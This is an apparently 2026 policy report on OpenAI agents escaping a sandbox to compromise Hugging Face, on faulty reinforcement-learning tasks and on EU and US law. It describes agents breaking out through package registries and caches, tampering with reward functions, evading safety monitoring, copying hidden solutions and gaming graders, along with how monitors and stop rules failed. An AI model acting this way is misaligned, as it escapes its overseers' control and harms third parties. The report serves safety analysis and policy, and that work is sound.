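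Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on its clusters. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. After the intrusion, which took place over a weekend, the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week".

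An ordinary criminal could have used these weaknesses, and Hugging Face owed its customers better protection. That doesn't reduce OpenAI's responsibility to Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in a test.

AI developers' safeguards also affected the clean-up. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models, but the safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to the programme that gives trusted security teams fewer restrictions. That access would have been more useful during the attack. A developer could arrange it in advance for companies its agents are likely to encounter.

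### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and stopped all training and use of the research model. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, and it is adding barriers to stop a compromised service from changing its own network rules. It is also building tools that use its models to test these barriers regularly.

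High-risk work is still allowed to reach one service, which supplies cached web content for particular tasks. This is another approved path, and OpenAI's experience with WebCache is a reason for caution. In May, agents used WebCache to create files on Hugging Face with other people's credentials and to set up a relay there. OpenAI found no link between this and the July intrusion. A cache that only returns stored pages is much safer than one that passes new requests on to live websites, so the risk depends heavily on which kind OpenAI allows.

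The most important change is in how OpenAI decides to stop a run. Programs now monitor the agents' reasoning and actions during frontier-model training and tests, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most serious alerts, on-call staff can end the run at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

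The new rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June if it had covered that day's alert. The alert was genuine and the responders understood its cause, which under the rule would have been a reason to pause. In June, a run continued unless somebody decided otherwise. The 2026 plan ties the rule to alerts from the programs that read the agents' reasoning, but the June alert came from an ordinary security tool. OpenAI should apply the rule to both kinds of alert.

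OpenAI also promises to define who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart, but it hasn't published the names or roles of these people. It is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its searches for this behaviour after studying the incident, so its monitoring would naturally do well on this case.

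Instructions may help too. In early experiments, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the system prompt and surrounding software from its public products. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it used in July. A hundredfold drop would reduce 700 attackers to seven, which is a great improvement but still unsafe, since one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and all the others got them through the message board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents either. OpenAI is working on both the controls and the models' behaviour.

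### Singapore's advisory

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it. Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, responded with *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository*, which gives separate recommendations to organisations that run agents and to those that host or use models.

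The first group should treat test agents as untrusted, isolate their networks and define their targets. IMDA names internal package registries and build caches as possible ways out, and recommends patching them, monitoring them and giving them as few permissions as possible. It also recommends keeping a lasting record of every agent action. The second group should tightly control any dataset that can run code, keep few credentials on each machine and divide clusters so that one stolen credential doesn't give access to the others.

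This division matches what OpenAI and Hugging Face each controlled, and the point about package registries is more specific than anything in the cloud industry's charts for AI. But the advisory is not binding, and it has no separate advice for benchmark authors or companies like JFrog that make the supporting software. It recommends logging and monitoring but does not specify who should stop a run when monitoring detects a problem, which was the problem OpenAI faced on 27 June.

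One recommendation could also interfere with another. IMDA wants commercial models to block large numbers of requests that contain real attack commands, but Hugging Face was sending such requests when it tried to investigate the intrusion. To address this, IMDA recommends that organisations keep an open-weight model ready on their own machines. This is sensible for a company of Hugging Face's size but harder for a small one without the hardware or staff to run the model.

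## Faulty training tasks and who must certify them

No OpenAI model had solved most of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board in July 2026. Those agents were taking a test, so nothing they tried changed the model's weights. Training on such a task can do lasting damage. If nobody can solve a task the way its builder intended, or if its grader accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces whatever passed instead, and the model may carry the habit to other tasks. Somebody therefore has to check tasks before a model trains on them, but builders, developers and outside auditors can each see only some of the possible faults.

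### How a mistake becomes a habit

Suppose an agent must work out a company's average monthly sales from a spreadsheet, and the framework starts eight attempts. In six, the agent tries to do the calculation, and in the other two it looks through the grader's files for the expected answer.

If the builder has put the answer out of reach, the two attempts that look for it fail. Suppose four of the six honest attempts succeed and the other two fail because of mistakes. GRPO's original weighting then gives each success a weight of +1 and each failure a weight of −1, so the update discourages looking for the answer.

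Now suppose the builder leaves the answer where the agent can read it, and then also forgets to include the spreadsheet.

| Version of the task | Honest success | Honest failure | Looking up the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Answer left within reach | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Answer left within reach, spreadsheet missing | Impossible | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The agent behaves the same way in all three versions, but looking up the answer goes from being penalised to being the only behaviour that earns a reward. In the last version, the update also discourages all six honest attempts, including any in which the agent correctly reported that the spreadsheet was missing.

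A minimum pass rate, a common quality filter, can let these tasks through. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum of around 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Models never pass an impossible task with a secure grader, so the filter removes it. But the version with the missing spreadsheet has a 25% pass rate, so it looks usefully difficult. One founder mentioned a better check, which is to have a second person solve the task without seeing the answer.

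Faulty environments can also teach an agent bad habits even when it doesn't cheat. Auriel W, who has worked on RL for Google's Gemini, describes a simulated sales system that returns out-of-date records when it is busy. The agent makes a sensible decision based on the wrong record, loses the reward, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. She advises teams to fix the environment before blaming the model if more than 5% of attempts fail because of the environment.

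### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on the model Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model had begun writing these notes even on tasks that didn't. It had also learned to pile on disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic restored weights saved before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments and resumed training.

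OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it forms beliefs about its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Mythos Preview's notes look like an early case. In them, the model addressed a reviewer who wasn't there, which also illustrates why a faulty environment can matter beyond its own task.

A rollback loses little training only if somebody notices the problem early. Anthropic did not detect an earlier model's tendency to reward hack until late in training, and it had been building monitoring tools since then. These grew from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. But by spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and new faults appeared faster than staff could fix or remove them.

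Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, in a fraction of its runs. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for its written reasoning may learn to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic traced the problem to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its production environments. Inspecting individual tasks would probably have missed it, because the fault was in the system around them. Training on the chain of thought could also weaken safeguards elsewhere, since both Anthropic and OpenAI now use monitors that read a model's reasoning.

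In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that every reward and environment must follow. The staff responsible for each environment tested and repaired it, and each repaired environment had to be certified again before another training run could use it. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfigurations.

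That figure probably understates how often new environments are faulty, because those in production had already been through some review. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the faulty environments a model could exploit, rather than just being broken, or how many came from vendors.

The new process still let some faults through. Human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, though it doesn't explain why the reviewers made these mistakes. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the July incidents, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August.

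### Training a model on 80 bad environments

To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic deliberately trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of its real environments. Models had exploited some of them in actual training runs, and reviewers had identified the others as exploitable. Anthropic then placed the model in simulations based partly on the UK AISI and Hugging Face incidents, where another language model generated the result of each action.

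The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, both Anthropic's and other companies'. It would tamper with its own reward function, and would give advice on building biological weapons if that satisfied a grader. It also tried repeatedly to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none of them misbehaved to the same degree.

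The comparison with the earlier version is the most useful part because it rules out the possibility that the model had always behaved this way. It doesn't fully separate the effect of the faults from the effect of more reinforcement learning. To do that, Anthropic would need to train another copy for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, and its August summary doesn't mention such a run. Every environment in the experiment was also exploitable, a far higher share than in the production mix, where Anthropic flagged somewhat over a tenth, and not all of those for reward hacking. The experiment is good evidence that bad environments can produce dangerous conduct, but it doesn't establish how many a developer can safely tolerate.

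Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, and that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents that did occur. The experiment is consistent with both suspicions, but nobody has tested either on the production models. Anthropic also says that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to reward hack in its production coding environments also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute followed this up and found some of the same effect outside a production system. They released their code, so other researchers can check the result.

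### Missing files and tools at OpenAI

OpenAI's evidence comes from ordinary training. On 8 May 2026, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on several files in Google Drive. It couldn't open them because its sandbox had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent worked on it for a long time and eventually tried, without success, to reach the internet through the package mirror. Four days later, a similar task with a missing file led to the note that started the first message board.

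In another training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the tool it was given had no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, took control of parts of the machine that were supposed to be off limits, and changed the time from there. It received a positive reward. Another agent was supposed to recreate a software library by testing a hidden original. It got access to the original and copied it instead, and also received a positive reward.

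The spreadsheet task complicates the case for closed networks. It may have worked on a machine with internet access, and the sandbox correctly blocked the connection. The fault appeared only when the two were combined. An engineer who sets up one task by hand will see the error and fix it, but in a large training run, often only the agent encounters it. A framework that closes the network by default should therefore also prevent tasks from starting if it can't meet their declared requirements.

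OpenAI later searched its agents' reasoning and found that they had tried to probe and exploit their environment more often over part of one training run. That run contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. These attempts were particularly common when tools or internet access were missing or broken. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes only that reinforcing this behaviour "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

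The caution is justified because several other things could have caused the same rise. The model was presumably becoming more capable, and a more capable agent can find more to probe even if its inclinations stay the same. The tasks may have changed too. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that a developer might discard a task once about 70% of attempts pass and move on to harder ones. If OpenAI did this, impossible tasks would have made up a growing share of the remaining tasks. OpenAI also improved its search with hindsight, and it has published this trend for only one run.

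OpenAI could narrow down the cause of the rise in probing by giving an early and a late copy of the model the same mix of sound and faulty tasks. If the late copy probed more even on the sound tasks, the change in tasks couldn't explain the rise. To show that faulty tasks caused it, OpenAI would have to train two copies identically, except that one would get the faulty tasks and the other would get repaired versions. Anthropic's experiment comes closer to this comparison because Anthropic chose the faulty environments in advance. Together, the two companies' evidence makes a causal link likely, but the size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown.

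The outside investigation at OpenAI can't settle the matter because METR (2026) concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July rather than the earlier training. METR has since called for outside experts to investigate whether misbehaviour comes from specific training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI plans to set thresholds at which staff must step in during a training run. It is also expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task or stopping safely. In the spreadsheet example, such a grader would count an honest report of the missing file as a success rather than a failure. But the grader must be able to confirm that the file is missing. If it rewarded every claim that a task was broken, the model could learn to give up on hard tasks.

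### How common are faulty tasks?

Most published figures come from public coding benchmarks, which anyone can inspect. These benchmarks usually grade a fix with the project's own tests. A programmer wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so they may reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports on a review of suspect tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI. Automated reviewers judged 27% of the benchmark to be broken, and experienced engineers put the figure at 34%. Scale AI then repaired its own benchmark with the AI company Reflection AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe how they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). Many repairs were small, such as stating an exact value that the tests already required, so the share of badly broken tasks was lower than 66%.

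Other researchers have looked for tasks that an agent can pass without solving. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had models write fixes designed to fool the tests, then ran each one alongside the correct fix to see whether the two behaved differently. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes three models that were told to cheat on command-line tasks without seeing the grader. The audit in *Veritas* (2026) ran prepared answers through the official graders of several benchmarks.

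| Tasks examined | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that a model often failed | OpenAI | 59% had serious faults |
| 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | About 30% broken |
| 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Rajan | 22% accepted a fix that behaved differently from the correct one |
| 1,860 command-line tasks | *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* | 22% could be passed without solving them |
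| 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam | *Veritas* | 33% accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one |
| Anthropic's production environments | Anthropic | Over 10% flagged |

These rates aren't directly comparable. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because a model struggled with them, so we can infer little from the 59% about the rest of that benchmark. The method can also change the rate, even on the same tasks. For DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, *Veritas* reports that 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the correct fix with one piece missing. When Rajan had a model attack DeepSWE, the attack succeeded on only 9 of 112 tasks. A missing piece isn't always important, and one quick attack won't find every weakness, so the true rate could lie between the two.

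The rate also depends on which model is attacking. Rajan's figure of 22% came from Claude Sonnet 4, and on the same tasks the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 58%. Both models saw part of the correct fix, which an agent in training would not. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32%. A task that was safe for last year's model may therefore be unsafe for this year's, much as AISI's open internet access was.

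Models exploit these weaknesses less often than they could. Rajan checked successful attempts that developers had used, or published for use, in training coding agents. Reviewing models judged 6.9% of the attempts in one set to be wrong fixes, 5.4% in another and 2.3% in a third, but no person checked these verdicts. One of the rewarded programs was a login service with some of its security checks removed. Another recognised the random numbers used in the test and returned answers from a table.

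Open networks made cheating much easier. Before Dan and colleagues closed the network on SWE-Bench Pro, a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. Some agents then tampered with software packages inside their sandboxes. The tampering could work because the original grader ran in the sandbox the agent had just used. The builders now grade every solution in a fresh container.

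Customers might not notice any of this in their scores. Rajan cites an experiment on short programming exercises in which training with leaky tests changed the results on new problems by only 0.20 points. It was one small experiment, but it suggests that the buyers who evaluate a purchased batch by training with and without it could easily approve tasks that teach cheating.

### What it takes to check a task

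Dan and colleagues checked the instructions they repaired by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, write a solution from the new instructions alone. They accepted a repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. They also confirmed that, for every task in the final set, the reference solution passed and an empty answer failed.

Anthropic could handle disputed flags using Scale AI's method. Scale AI's engineers also rejected many warnings, leaving 45 of the 200 flagged tasks unchanged, but they had to cite the exact line that supported each decision. The most important flags went to a second reviewer and then to the project team. A reviewer under pressure to keep training data flowing would find it harder to dismiss a real fault under those rules.

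The 23 engineers spent 404 hours on this, or about 33 minutes for each of the original 731 tasks. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, that is roughly $55 a task. It would add less than 3% to the price of a $2,000 task but more than a quarter to the price of a $200 one, so sellers of cheap tasks have a strong reason to skip it. Their customers have less reason to let them. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each training task, whatever the task itself cost. (The 404 hours may leave out an earlier round of repairs, so the full cost could be higher.)

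The repaired benchmark still wasn't secure. Rajan attacked 100 of the repaired tasks with Sonnet 5.5 and fooled the tests in 23 of them, in some cases after letting the model read the tests. The engineer's solution had shown that the task could be solved from its instructions, but checking whether the tests could be passed without solving it takes a separate attempt to cheat.

Models can help with these checks, but their judgments are unreliable. When Rajan asked a model to write tests that would block known cheats, 62% of the usable ones rejected the correct fix. In one run, a second model rated seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan had made a similar mistake in the first version of the paper, relying on such judgments to report that nine of 11 tasks were repaired.

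### Builder, developer or independent auditor

The builder is best placed to certify that a task has a solution and that the grader accepts it, because it knows what the task is for and can repair a fault for every customer at once. But it is likely to overestimate somewhat how many of its tasks are feasible. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study of automatically generated web environments, the builders' internal check rated 94.8% of tasks as feasible. When the same team audited a sample by other means, the figures were 92.9% and 91.7%. If the lowest figure is right, the internal check missed more than a third of the infeasible tasks. A vendor paid by the task has less reason to check carefully than these researchers did.

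A builder's certificate also can't cover what happens after delivery. The builder may not know that the customer's sandbox will block a file the task needs. If a language model grades the task, the customer may switch to a different model, and even the same model can grade inconsistently. In the MCP-Atlas benchmark, 72 of the 500 tasks that *Veritas* covers received different verdicts on identical answers.

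Only the developer can check the task on the system where it will run. It can also try to exploit the task with its newest model, which vendors usually don't have, and read what agents do during training. The developer therefore has to certify tasks too, whatever the vendor has promised. But relying on the developer alone is risky, since Anthropic had the tools and the motive and still fell behind. A developer also has little reason to tell competitors about faults it finds. If several labs have bought the same task, one may repair it while the others keep training on the faulty version.

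An independent auditor has no training deadline to meet, and the work need not cost much. Rajan spent $2.51 checking 384 rewarded attempts from a set Nvidia published. Getting access is harder, because developers treat their training tasks as trade secrets and many of their best models are not public. An auditor could work on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, but would struggle to check millions of tasks there.

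Sampling would make independent auditing manageable. Suppose an auditor examines 100 randomly chosen tasks from a batch of 5,000 and finds ten faulty. The fault rate for the whole batch is then probably between 5% and 17%, which is enough to reject the batch or to contradict a vendor who promised 2%. But the auditor can't repair the batch from this sample, because it identifies only ten of the perhaps 500 faulty tasks. Independent auditing therefore works well as a check on other people's certificates but can't replace them.

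The builder should certify each task before selling it, and the developer should certify it again before training, with an auditor sampling the work of both. The developer should have the final say because it decides when the weights change. Each certificate should state the task version, the network access the task needs, any model used for grading, and the model used to test whether the task can be cheated. The developer should repeat that test whenever it starts training a substantially stronger model.

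Vendors also need a way to withdraw a certificate. When a developer finds a fault in a task it bought, it should have to tell the vendor, and the vendor should have to tell every other customer, as Irregular did when Anthropic reported the open network.

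## How the law assigns duties to suppliers of parts

The main AI and product-safety laws in the European Union and the United States do not require environment vendors to certify their tasks, or developers to tell the vendor when they find a faulty task. These laws mostly regulate finished products, but a training run can do harm before a finished product exists. Several of the duties in these laws also take effect too late to cover the 2026 incidents.

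| Rule | Who has the duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Makers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of software and connected devices | 11 September 2026 |
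| EU Cyber Resilience Act, secure design | Makers of software and connected devices | 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive, revised | Makers of products and components | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2027 |

Of these rules, only Article 55 and SB 53 applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

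### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) is the AI Act's one rule aimed directly at suppliers of parts. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement covers the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A system is high-risk if it serves certain listed purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, or is a safety component of certain regulated products. According to Hartnett (2024), in *State of Open*, the Act's explanatory recitals count services for training, testing and evaluating models among these supplies, so an environment vendor can be a supplier under Article 25(4).

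In practice the rule doesn't cover most environment vendors. A general-purpose model isn't a high-risk system by itself. If a recruitment firm builds a hiring tool on one, the firm needs an agreement with the lab that supplied the model, but it probably has no dealings with a vendor that once sold the lab coding tasks. That agreement concerns whether the finished hiring tool complies, so it needn't mention the network access of a training sandbox. The rule is also not yet in force. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, most of them to December 2027.

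The EU AI Act exempts maintainers of open-source frameworks from the written agreements required by Article 25(4). The exemption covers tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is itself a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages the makers of these tools to publish documentation such as data sheets. Some exemption makes sense, because a volunteer could hardly negotiate written agreements with thousands of strangers. But it depends on the licence and not on the maker's size, so it covers a free sandbox manager from Alibaba as well as one from a student. The Act is stricter about complete AI systems. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that an open-source system loses its exemption if it is high-risk.

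The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* contains a duty that could be useful in agent training. When a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". Nobody owes outside users of Alibaba's ROCK such a notice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, may also publish voluntary contract terms for suppliers of high-risk systems. Labs could borrow these terms for environments if they cover network access.

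### Does the AI Act cover tests?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before release. Read alone, these provisions would put nearly all of the 2026 incidents outside the Act. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have argued this.

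The opposing argument starts from Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. Developers must assess and mitigate serious risks from the model's development as well as from its sale and use. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run and expects developers to keep reducing risks from then on. The word "development" in Article 55 would seem to have little meaning if everything before release were exempt.

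The two sets of provisions can be reconciled if the Act applies to a model only once it is released, but the developer's duties then also cover the period before release. Oddly, this would mean that nobody can be certain during a run whether the duties apply, because that depends on whether the developer later releases the model. A developer could also avoid the duties by abandoning a model that had misbehaved. OpenAI stopped using the research model behind about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

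The Commission's guidelines offer a way around this problem by treating everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as the same model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a model it sells in Europe, the duties would cover both. However, the guidelines are only the Commission's view, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

The EU AI Act may also apply when a developer uses its own model internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the exemption in Article 2(8) ends once a model is deployed, even if only to the developer's own staff. On this reading, Anthropic's October cases from internal use are easier to bring under the Act than its security tests. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise concludes that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.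 Pistillo still considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, and finds it unclear whether Article 2(8) exempts every stage of training, including reinforcement learning.

Article 2(6) of the AI Act separately exempts models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly and looks for guidance in the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research partly as work "under controlled conditions". A lab whose agents had reached someone else's servers would have difficulty meeting that condition. But the AI Act itself doesn't contain it, and Pistillo doubts how well the comparison with chemicals holds.

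The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A test that deliberately uses the live internet fits that description better than one that reaches it by accident. Neither fits well, because the Act defines such testing mainly as a way to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements.

### What developers must report, and to whom

Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and to protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. The cybersecurity duty is mainly about preventing theft of the model. The broader duty to mitigate risks covers harm the model could do to outsiders.

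The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into specific steps. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that its alternative way of doing so is adequate.

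Signatories must make a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguard that failed. OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own test by the time it told Hugging Face on 20 July, so if the Code covers the intrusion, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July at the latest.

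Developers don't have to file a separate report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. They only have to consider near misses when they assess risks. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, when agents were reaching other systems inside the company, would probably have counted as a near miss at most.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower than the Code's list. It covers deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen credentials and a few hundred rows of company data don't clearly fit any of these categories. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on the definition, but it covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes reports under Article 55. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If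 We’re Lucky*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI reported to the Commission that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived. Reports under Article 55 are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge whether a developer met its deadline. Article 55 also doesn't require a developer to notify an organisation attacked by its agents.

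The Commission has begun to test the limits of its powers. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin. Among other things, the office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. Both companies could object that the Commission had no power to fine anyone until August, after most of the intrusions, and could also rely on the research exemption.

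No supplier is publicly known to have received a request. This follows from the Act, which has the AI Office supervise companies that provide models. The Office can ask Anthropic how it checked Irregular's network, but Irregular has no duty under Article 55.

### European rules for software products

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies more directly to the makers of environments and frameworks, because it covers software sold in the EU whether or not it contains AI. From December 2027, manufacturers must assess the security risks of their products, ship the products with secure default settings, and supply security updates for as long as people can be expected to use them, normally at least five years. They must also vet components made by others, including free ones, and report any vulnerability they find in a component to its maintainer.

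An environment that a vendor sells as a software package probably counts as a product under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. If it is tailor-made for a business customer, the vendor and customer can agree on less secure defaults. A sandbox that customers rent online, like Modal's, mostly falls outside the Act, which covers online services only where they form part of a product.

The CRA places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards". A steward is an organisation, often a non-profit foundation, that is not the manufacturer of a piece of free software but gives lasting support to it and intends it for commercial use. Stewards must adopt a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities. They don't have to ship secure defaults, and the authorities cannot fine them. A company that publishes free software to sell related services may be a manufacturer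 instead. If Anyscale were one, its old position that users must secure their own networks would be hard to reconcile with a manufacturer's duty to ship secure defaults.

The CRA's reporting duties have applied to manufacturers since September 2026. A manufacturer has 24 hours to give an early warning after learning that a "malicious actor" has exploited a flaw in its product, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. OpenAI's agents exploited four previously unknown flaws in JFrog's Artifactory before these duties began. If the same thing happened now, it would be unclear whether an agent in a test counts as a malicious actor. Its developer meant no harm, and the CRA does not require reports of flaws found through good-faith security testing. But that exemption would be hard to apply to an agent that went on to attack a third party.

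The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers compensate people for damage from defects, even if the manufacturers were not careless. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective, and an injured person can then claim the full amount from either company. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers developed and supplied it outside commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into its own product is responsible for the software's defects.

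The directive doesn't help most of the organisations that agents have attacked, because only natural persons can claim under it. It covers death, injury, property damage and lost or corrupted data, but excludes property that people use only for work and data they use professionally. Hugging Face could not have claimed under it even if it had applied in July. A person might be able to claim if an agent deleted their family photos.

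### Reporting and intent in American law

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The threshold for reporting is high. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Hugging Face intrusion fell far short of this. The remaining category requires no actual harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. There is a case for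 reporting under this category because OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scorer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on software rather than deception. The case isn't strong, because the scorer did not exist and a link to catastrophic risk would be hard to prove.

SB 53 covers work inside a lab more clearly than the AI Act does. Pistillo notes that it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Its duties apply only to developers, so an environment vendor or evaluation partner has no duties under it.

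New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027, so it does not cover the 2026 incidents.

The main federal law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors could easily show that intent for a human hacker. With an agent, the developer's staff usually didn't intend to access the victim's computer, and the law can't charge the agent because it is not a person. A court could attribute the agent's choices to the company that ran it, as it would an employee's, but courts already recognise that employees have intentions. If a developer had watched its agents leave a sandbox and then restarted the same run unchanged, it would find it harder to claim that the next intrusion was an accident.

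Victims can sue under the same law, but they face the same difficulty over intent. They also cannot use it to sue over negligently designed software, which is the most natural complaint against a framework maintainer or environment builder. Their remaining option is an ordinary negligence claim, which requires proving that someone failed to take reasonable care. Many American states restrict such claims between strangers if the loss is purely financial.

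Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) briefly mentions a lawsuit over the intrusion. The advisory from Singapore's IMDA creates no liability.

### A freight company in Lyon

An invented case shows how these rules combine. A vendor in Dublin sells 5,000 tasks to labs in Europe and America. One task depends on a file from a website that has since closed. A California lab that sells its models in Europe loads the tasks into a free framework published by a non-profit foundation. The framework has no network setting, as its documentation explains. The lab does not check its sandboxes, which are open to the internet.

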